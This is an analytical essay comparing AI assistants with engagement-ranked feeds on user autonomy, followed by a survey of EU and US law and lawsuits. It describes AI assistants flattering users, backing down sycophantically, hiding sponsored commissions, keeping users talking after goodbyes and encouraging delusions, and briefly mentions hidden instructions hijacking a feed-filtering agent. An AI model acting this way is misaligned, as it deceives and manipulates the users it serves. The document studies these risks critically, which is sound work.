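Writers who compare AI assistants with prediction-based platforms disagree about whether assistants repeat the problem, make it worse or replace it with a different one. A video app might keep someone up past midnight, for example, while an assistant might leave them unable to write their own letters. Some writers also hope that assistants could protect people from platforms' feeds.

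### The same cycle

Li and colleagues make the most careful case that the concern is the same. Assistants and platforms both observe what a user does, infer something about her, adapt what they present and observe how she responds. The table is based on their comparison.

| Step | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Clicks, follows, viewing time | Requests, corrections, confidences, return visits |
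| Infer | What she is likely to engage with | Her goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Adapt | Reorders existing posts | Rewords its explanations, questions and advice |
| Influence | Repeated exposure, other people's reactions | Reassurance, recommendations, argument |
| Observe again | New clicks change the ranking | Her next request builds on the last reply |

Each interaction affects the next. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. Similarly, the question Ruth asks an assistant tomorrow may depend on the answer she got today, so her requests, like her clicks, are not independent evidence of what she wants.

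Li and colleagues call the comparison conceptual and do not claim the two technologies do equal harm. They suspect the cycle may be tighter in an assistant, partly because people use one assistant for many purposes. Something Ruth reveals while asking about her sister could affect the advice she gets about her savings. An assistant can also ask for information it lacks, whereas a feed gets information only when she reacts to something.

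However, a good physiotherapist follows the same cycle. She watches how Ruth moves, guesses what is wrong, changes the exercises and watches again. The cycle threatens Ruth's autonomy only if something other than her own goals determines how the system adapts.

The last row of the table also omits a distinction that Li and colleagues draw between adapting within a conversation, retrieving notes from earlier ones and retraining the underlying model. For example, an assistant can remember Ruth's sore back without having learned that mentioning it makes her buy things.

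Olof-Ors and Smit argue that humanlike chatbots are a new strategy for an old business model, which is to collect data about people and use it to influence what they buy. In their view, a friendly manner also protects the company, because users who think of the chatbot as a companion may forget who runs it and may come to see regulation as an attack on a relationship. When Replika removed explicit content from its companion app in 2023, some users compared the change to a lobotomy.

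This argument fits an assistant that sells advertising better than one that charges a subscription and loses money on its heaviest users. It also infers that companies intend to create attachment because they benefit from it. A company may profit from users' attachment without having designed the product to cause it, since a model trained on human conversation will tend to sound human anyway. One remedy Olof-Ors and Smit propose, a ban on using messages to target advertisements, would remove one incentive to encourage users to confide in an assistant, but it would not stop the assistant from flattering them into renewing their subscriptions.

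### Why a trusted adviser might be worse

Crawford (2024) predicts in *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* that personal agents will have far more power than earlier technology to direct what people buy and read. She argues that people will give an agent access to their lives because it seems to be on their side, when it serves its maker's priorities. She expects each user to get a version of reality made for "an audience of one", from a service so convenient that questioning it will seem absurd.

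*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, is more cautious but identifies several ways this could happen. People are more likely to believe a speaker who seems trustworthy and knowledgeable, and an assistant that can discuss almost anything in a suitable tone may seem to know more than it does. Advice that fits a person's circumstances can increase this trust. An assistant can also mislead people by disclosing only some of its aims. In one of the report's examples, a fitness assistant truthfully tells a user that it is improving her health, but not that it does this partly to keep her using the app.

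The report adds that the relationship matters. People expect a shop to advertise and can discount what it tells them. They do not expect advertising from a friend or therapist, so a sales pitch may be more objectionable, and more effective, when it comes from an assistant they treat as one.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that AI agents might do more harm to each person than feeds and targeted advertisements, which usually do little. An agent with as much information about its user as a close friend has could find the argument or the moment that would sway her.

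The experiments give this view some support, since short conversations with a chatbot shifted political opinions, while removing political advertisements from people's feeds had no detectable effect. But the comparison is unfair, because the researchers paid people to hold the conversations, whereas anyone can scroll past an advertisement. Personal information about the participants also added very little to the chatbots' persuasiveness, and the chatbots relied mainly on facts, which a stranger could also supply.

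The evidence that assistants can be more persuasive than feeds is stronger than the evidence that intimacy is the reason. Months of private conversation might make assistants more persuasive, but the persuasion experiments did not test this. A greater ability to influence people is also not bad in itself. As the report led by Gabriel says, an assistant might legitimately use it to help people keep to their own long-term plans.

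### Why it might matter that the user can ask

One argument for treating assistants differently from platforms is that users can question an assistant's recommendations. When an assistant recommends a mattress, a user can ask for its reasons, challenge them and demand an alternative, which she can't do with a video that plays automatically. On this view, the danger is more that users will trust an assistant when they shouldn't, and lose some of their independent judgement, than that it will capture their attention.

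Some writers think social media and AI assistants push public opinion in opposite directions. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who argues that social media moved power from experts to the public and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested widely used chatbots on questions about policy and society. He reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026) that the results strongly support the idea that chatbots reduce polarisation.

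These are reasons to expect the content to differ, but they do not show that users examine it. A person who accepts expert opinion because a chatbot repeated it may hold more accurate beliefs without having weighed any reasons. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people who followed an AI's recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Users who want to object must first notice a problem. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), people often mistake manipulative dialogue for ordinary helpfulness, and a long conversation may also contain plenty of real help.

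Knowing about AI does not reliably make people careful. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that people who rated their own AI literacy more highly trusted an AI's competence less but relied on it more.

An objection is also useful only if the assistant responds to it in the right way. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's answers are wrong. When Ruth objects, it backs down 90% of the time if it was wrong and 10% of the time if it was right. If it backs down, the probability that it was wrong is:

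(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Ruth has learned something by objecting. But if a sycophantic assistant backs down 90% of the time whether it was right or wrong, the probability stays at 20%, so she learns nothing when it concedes.

Crawford anticipates the objection that users start the conversation. She accepts that they have "the power of the prompt" but thinks the system's design matters more. Her argument is persuasive in the mattress example, because Ruth's request determined the subject of the reply but not which brands it mentioned. Ruth also opened the video app herself, so starting an exchange is not enough to make what follows her own choice. Some companion apps also tried to keep people talking after they had said goodbye, an old-fashioned way to capture attention.

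Users can ask an assistant for its reasons, which is still an advantage over a feed. A careful user can learn things by asking that she could not learn by scrolling. This protects her only to the extent that she asks and the answers are honest.

### Assistants that filter feeds

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that assistants could replace the systems that now rank people's feeds. An ordinary recommender learns what a post is like mainly from who reacts to it, so it needs records of many people's behaviour, and the largest platforms have the most. A language model can read the post instead, so it could choose posts for a user without tracking anyone.

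Their proposed system has four parts:

- a description of her preferences in ordinary language, which she can read and edit
- a record of what it has already shown her
- a way to find new material, either on one platform or across the web
- a model that compares this material with her preferences and ranks it

Ruth might write, "Show me news from my friends and anything about the road charge, but no feuds, and nothing after half past ten." If the system showed her a feud anyway, she could ask why and correct the description. Lazar and colleagues want such a system to serve considered preferences, meaning the choices a person would make with good options and enough information and self-control. What Ruth watches at midnight would then no longer count for more than what she says she wants.

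Researchers are already working on parts of this idea. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is about controlling recommenders through ordinary language, and *iAgent* (2025) proposes an agent that shields users from a recommender. *AgentRecommender* (2026) also puts the customisation on the user's side. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines a language model that reorders YouTube's recommendations without changing the system that found them. Reordering recommendations is easier than searching the whole web, but YouTube still chooses which ones are available to reorder.

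Many people may not want to describe their preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls this a central challenge, and Lazar and colleagues admit they have no easy solution. If Ruth writes two sentences about her preferences and never returns to them, the assistant will have to guess the rest, perhaps from her clicks. If she asks why it chose a post, its answer may also be inaccurate, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced the result.

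Agents also create a security problem, because someone could hide instructions in a post that make Ruth's agent promote the post or reveal the information it has about her. Lazar and colleagues consider this a serious threat, though not clearly worse than the present situation. That may be too optimistic, since a hijacked agent would have a detailed description of her wishes and possibly the power to act for her.

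The most important reply is that if an assistant controls Ruth's feeds, whoever controls the assistant has power over her. Seth Lazar also co-wrote the fullest version of this reply, with Kapoor and Kolt. Today Ruth can compare what she reads on several platforms. If a single agent reads them all for her, its owner could influence which stories she hears about and how the agent words them. Switching to a rival agent would be hard, because it would not have years of information about her.

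*AI and My Values* (2026) points out that an AI system can mirror a person's values perfectly and still act against her interests. For example, the description of Ruth that helps an agent avoid feuds would also help a dishonest agent find a feud she could not resist.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intermediary. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes back and forth between two and may profit from both. They expect most early agents to be "platform agents", which work for the companies that run them, and they want "agent advocates" that work only for the user. An advocate might run on Ruth's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues recommend:

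- public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own
- common standards that let different agents and services work together safely
- competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out independent agents

They acknowledge that developers cannot yet guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company might start by building advocates and later change its mind. People may also choose a platform's agent because it is convenient. The early products fit their forecast, since OpenAI and Meta run Dots and Muse themselves.

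There is still a case for filtering feeds, but the protection depends on who controls the filter as well as how well it works. Ruth could copy a plain-language description and take it to a competitor, which she cannot do with a platform's model of her clicks. She would still lose anything the old agent had learned but not written down.

### Five differences, one at a time

An assistant can write a new reply to an objection a user has just raised, whereas a feed can only show what somebody has already made. This makes assistants more worrying if they serve someone else's goal and if tailored arguments work much better than general ones. The small effect of personal data gives some reason to doubt that tailored arguments do. But generation also makes the company easier to hold responsible, because it cannot blame another user for the words. The company can also correct them at the source, for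 instance by instructing the model to be accurate, which worked well in the conspiracy experiments.

Advice that Ruth asks an assistant for seems to respect her autonomy more than a clip that a platform shows her unprompted. This assumes that her request came from her own concerns and that the reply keeps to it. If she asks why she is tired and the assistant recommends a mattress, it has gone beyond her question. Asking can also lower her guard, since people have more reason to be suspicious of an advertisement than of an answer to their own question.

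A feed at least contains people who disagree with one another, whereas an assistant usually gives a single answer. That answer may be better than most posts, but its mistakes reach everyone who asks. Suppose a town gets its information from ten commentators with equal followings, each independently wrong on 20% of questions. On average 20% of people are misled, but more than half the town is misled at once on only about six questions in a thousand. If everyone switches to an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, the average falls to 5%, but the whole town is misled on fifty questions in a thousand.

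That favours the assistant for most private decisions and is more troubling for an election, where scattered errors might cancel out. The argument assumes that everyone gets the same answer and asks nobody else. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a short post, cites reports of "AI psychosis" as evidence against the claim that chatbots reduce polarisation. A sycophantic assistant may repeat each user's own beliefs, so thousands of people in a town with one assistant could each hear something different.

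Anyone can reply to a false public post, but Ruth and the provider may be the only ones who can see what her assistant told her. Li and colleagues add that a reviewer who reads a single reply can miss assumptions carried over from earlier ones. This makes an assistant harder to check unless someone examines whole conversations. However, a feed is more private than it looks, because outsiders can see the posts but not the order in which Ruth saw them. A conversation also leaves a transcript she can show to a friend. Companies could search such transcripts for harmful patterns, but that would expose more of their users' private lives.

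A feed takes up a user's time but leaves her to decide what to buy or believe. An assistant may save her time by making some of those decisions. According to the report led by Gabriel, people who delegate a decision to an assistant also subject it to the wishes of whoever actually controls the assistant. Delegation is therefore the greater risk if the controller's interests conflict with the user's and she cannot check the result. If the assistant acts in the user's interests, it may leave her freer than any feed does.

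Even loyal advice may be inappropriate for some decisions. The report discusses choices that change a person's values, such as whether to become a parent, and cites the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues that people have a right to discover through such choices who they will become. An adviser could give Ruth excellent reasons and still interfere with that right. The objection applies to human advisers too, so it would be strange to forbid an assistant to discuss the subject, but it is a reason for the assistant not to push her towards an answer.

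### Technology or business model

How each of these differences affects autonomy depends on the system's objective, so none of them determines whether an assistant is better or worse for autonomy than a feed. The table compares three services by what they reward.

| Service | What the company or the ranking rewards | How this could work against Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded assistant | Conversations that lead to clicks or sales | More talk of problems she can solve by buying something |
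| Subscription assistant | Renewals and good ratings | Flattery, or help that leaves her unable to manage alone |
| Feed ranked by stated preferences | Posts that match what she says she wants | A feed that favours her own side or her old interests |

The two assistants could use the same model and still not be equally worrying, because only the ad-funded one gives its maker a direct reason to mention mattresses. The feed uses older technology but may respect Ruth's wishes better than either assistant. In the simulation with Twitter users, ranking by stated preferences made timelines less angry, though it also removed many posts from political opponents.

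However, a company's source of income does not fully determine how its product behaves. OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o more than nine months before it began testing ads in ChatGPT, and a business funded by subscriptions might train on users' ratings just as readily as one funded by ads. It could also mistake clicks for preferences, as the party host did with the crisps. Changing the business model without changing what the system learns from could therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

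A company's source of income matters more for which training objectives it can afford to keep. A platform that sells advertising may lose money if a better feed helps Ruth get to bed on time. This loss is not inevitable, since the alternative ranking algorithms researchers tried on X slightly increased the time people spent there. A subscription service could offer the better feed without losing advertising revenue, but it would have to persuade her that a feed she uses less is worth paying for.

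An assistant trained to maximise the length of conversations would be optimised to keep Ruth's attention, much as her video app is. If a platform ranked its feed by what she would endorse the next morning, much of the complaint about autoplay would disappear. In this respect, the concern about manipulation depends on the system's objective, whether the system is an assistant or a platform. The technology affects how much harm a bad objective can do and whether Ruth can detect it by asking questions.

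Changing a system's objective helps less with dependence, which comes more from the technology itself. A system that answers almost any question encourages a kind of reliance that a feed of video clips does not. The objective still makes some difference, since a developer could reward an assistant for how well people manage without it, but many users would rather have a letter written for them than learn to write it themselves.

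A developer could test how much of the problem comes from advertising by giving the same model to two random groups of users. For several months, it would choose updates for one group by advertising revenue and for the other by subscription renewals, then ask outside reviewers to compare the advice. If both groups ended up with equally flattering assistants, removing the ads would not stop the flattery.

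## How the law treats manipulation by feeds and by assistants

Whether manipulation is illegal depends on what the system or the company did, how this affected people and, in some cases, how badly it hurt them. It seldom depends on what the company trained the system to maximise. Legislators also wrote many of the rules for one kind of product, so a technique that is illegal in a feed may be legal in a conversation with an assistant.

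### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a regulator who relies on its main ban on manipulation must show three things:

1. The AI system uses a technique that works below people's awareness, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
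3. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit a weakness due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator need not prove that anyone meant to distort behaviour, because an effect is enough for the second element. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it, even though the word "purposefully" in the first element seems to require intent. The ban is therefore closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. The third element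 has no counterpart in either account. Susser and colleagues think manipulation wrongs a person even when she benefits, but the AI Act does not forbid it in that case.

### Two cases under the same test

Suppose a regulator investigates Ruth's video app, which ranks clips by how long she will probably watch. The regulator also investigates an assistant whose operator has told it to favour a mattress company that pays commission, and not to disclose the payment.

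| Element | Ranked feed | Assistant with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Doubtful, because choosing clips she will probably watch is not obviously manipulative | Strong, because hiding the commission is deceptive |
| Distortion | Plausible for people who watch longer than they planned | Testable, by removing the sponsor's instruction and comparing what people buy |
| Significant harm | Minor for most people, possibly serious for a few | Usually a few hundred dollars |

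The technique is the hardest element to prove for the feed. The ban applies to what an AI system does, and autoplay and infinite scroll are ordinary software. The regulator would therefore have to show that the ranking model itself manipulates people, for example by learning to show Ruth cliffhangers when she is tired. The company would answer that it predicts what people want to watch, as television schedulers always have.

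Distortion is also hard to establish, because the Act refers to *informed* decisions, and the people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues lacked self-control more than information.

Harm is the hardest element to prove against the assistant. The operator's instruction is in writing, and a regulator could run the same conversations with and without it, much as researchers did with sponsored flights. But if Ruth pays $350 too much for a mattress that suits her, a court might not consider her loss significant. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so the regulator could try adding up the losses, which would total $35 million if 100,000 people each overpaid by $350. It is unclear whether many small losses can make one significant harm. An assistant that steered people in debt to a payday lender would be easier to prosecute, and the ban on exploiting someone's economic situation might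 cover it too.

### Rules that reach only platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a test that is easier for a regulator to meet, but it covers fewer services. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. However, *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the article excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. This exception is large because much of what a platform does to its users is commercial.

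Two other articles deal with recommender systems. Platforms must explain in their terms the main factors that determine what people see, and if they offer a choice of rankings, they must make it easy to reach. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a ranking that does not rely on profiling. Ruth can turn off personalised ranking on these largest platforms, but the replacement could still put the most popular posts first.

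The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to mental wellbeing. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. This approach avoids the difficulty with the AI Act because the Commission can examine the whole design at once.

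These rules mostly do not cover assistants. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, and an assistant does not spread private conversations to the public. A very large assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine and have to assess its risks, but Article 25 would still not apply to it.

Older consumer law fills part of the gap. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers all types of trader and includes misleading omissions. A hidden commission could well count as one, and a regulator would need to show only that the omission was likely to change an average consumer's decision. A sponsored assistant is therefore easier to challenge under the directive than under the AI Act. The directive is harder to apply to an assistant that flatters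 people or makes them dependent without selling them anything.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the final text enters into force. The Act would replace the 2005 directive and extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader that has an interface, including the makers of assistants. It would also ban ten specific tricks outright, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

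Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a company that keeps Ruth watching until midnight, even if she never buys anything.

The proposal's main response to compulsive use is to let users turn off the features that encourage it. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Press reports on the draft said the AI provision covered systems that simulate a human relationship to keep people talking. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that users would have to protect themselves. The Commission considered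 requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting businesses. Most people in the phone experiment used optional time limits, so many might use the setting if it were easy to find, but companies would have little reason to make it easy to find.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the category itself. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. The first point is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a person can want help using an app less without having a disorder, as many people in the phone experiment did.

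In *Digital Fairness Act* (May 2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger urged the Commission to make companies prove that their designs do not exploit consumers. This rule would suit cases like Ruth's, because the company holds the test results that could show whether autoplay overrides people's plans.

The rules on purchases by AI agents are stricter. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, only before some, or never. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a purchase or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask first, even if the user had chosen never to be asked. Ruth would learn about the commission on the $850 mattress, but the rule as Legal 500 describes it wouldn't require the agent to mention the similar one at $500. If an assistant only recommended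 a mattress and she bought it herself, she would have to rely on the general rules against misleading people.

The separate KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would give children more protection. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that social networks and video sites would have to turn off recommendations based on implicit engagement signals by default for users under 18. Companion chatbots and general assistants would need safeguards against designs likely to create emotional dependence.

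| EU rule | Status in December 2026 | Feeds | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Covered | Covered |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Covered, with exceptions | Mostly not covered |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Commercial practices | Commercial practices |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Covered | Covered, with special rules for agents that buy |
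| KIDS Act | Proposed, adoption not expected before 2028 | Users under 18 | Users under 18 |

### The K.G.M. verdict

In the United States, the most important decision so far came from a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified only as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she had withdrawn from family and friends, developed depression and body dysmorphia, and run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She sued Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial.

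Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the five-week trial in Los Angeles. The woman's lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps defective products. They showed the jury a Meta document stating that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and to her therapist, who had never noted social media as a cause of her problems.

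On 25 March 2026, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% ($4.2 million) and Google for 30% ($1.8 million). According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. Google said YouTube also planned to appeal.

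To find negligence, the jurors had to think it more likely than not that the apps' careless design had contributed substantially to Kaley's problems. They did not have to decide that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one. The punitive damages imply a harsher judgement, because California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

The verdict does not establish that autoplay or infinite scroll harms most users. The jury heard about several features together and could not observe how Kaley would have fared with any one of them removed. The verdict also does not bind juries in the roughly 2,000 related lawsuits, although it gives both sides an idea of what a claim might be worth.

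Negligence is also different from manipulation, since a carmaker can be negligent about brakes without influencing anyone's decisions. Kaley's account of being unable to stay away from her feeds concerns self-control, but a test based on what people would have chosen in advance hardly fits a child of six. The case is weaker evidence that feeds take away adults' autonomy than that companies owe children more care.

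### Whether design can be separated from speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over design. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that design can't be separated from content in this way. He imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm must come from the content. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

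The example shows that design needs appealing content to have an effect, but design could still add to the effect of that content. To test this, a company could show two groups the same clips and turn autoplay off for one of them. Any difference in how long they watched would be due to the design.

Masnick's objection is much stronger for ranking, because deciding which post goes first is an editorial choice. If courts could punish platforms for any ranking that upset a reader, cautious sites might remove lawful posts about war or illness. A rule that requires a pause between videos carries less of this risk than one that controls what a platform recommends. The verdict gives companies little guidance, because an award of damages does not specify which feature to change.

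### Claims against chatbot makers

The maker of an assistant cannot easily blame another user for the assistant's replies, but it can argue that the replies are protected speech. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, made this argument when it was sued by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the argument at an early stage of the case. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

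Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unsettled claims may recover little. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, the company said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the sale would include user data, except data from users under 18. The buyer may therefore come to own people's conversations with their AI companions.

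The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Where the states rely on misleading claims about safety, they do not have to show that a conversation manipulated anyone. New Mexico won $375 million from Meta in March 2026 partly by showing that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms.

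California has also regulated companion chatbots directly. Its law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It could therefore include some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Operators must:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
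- have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law does little about the ways a chatbot might keep an adult talking. Legislators removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to continue. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactic that kept people longest was answering a goodbye by hinting at one more secret. A companion that does this could still meet all three requirements.
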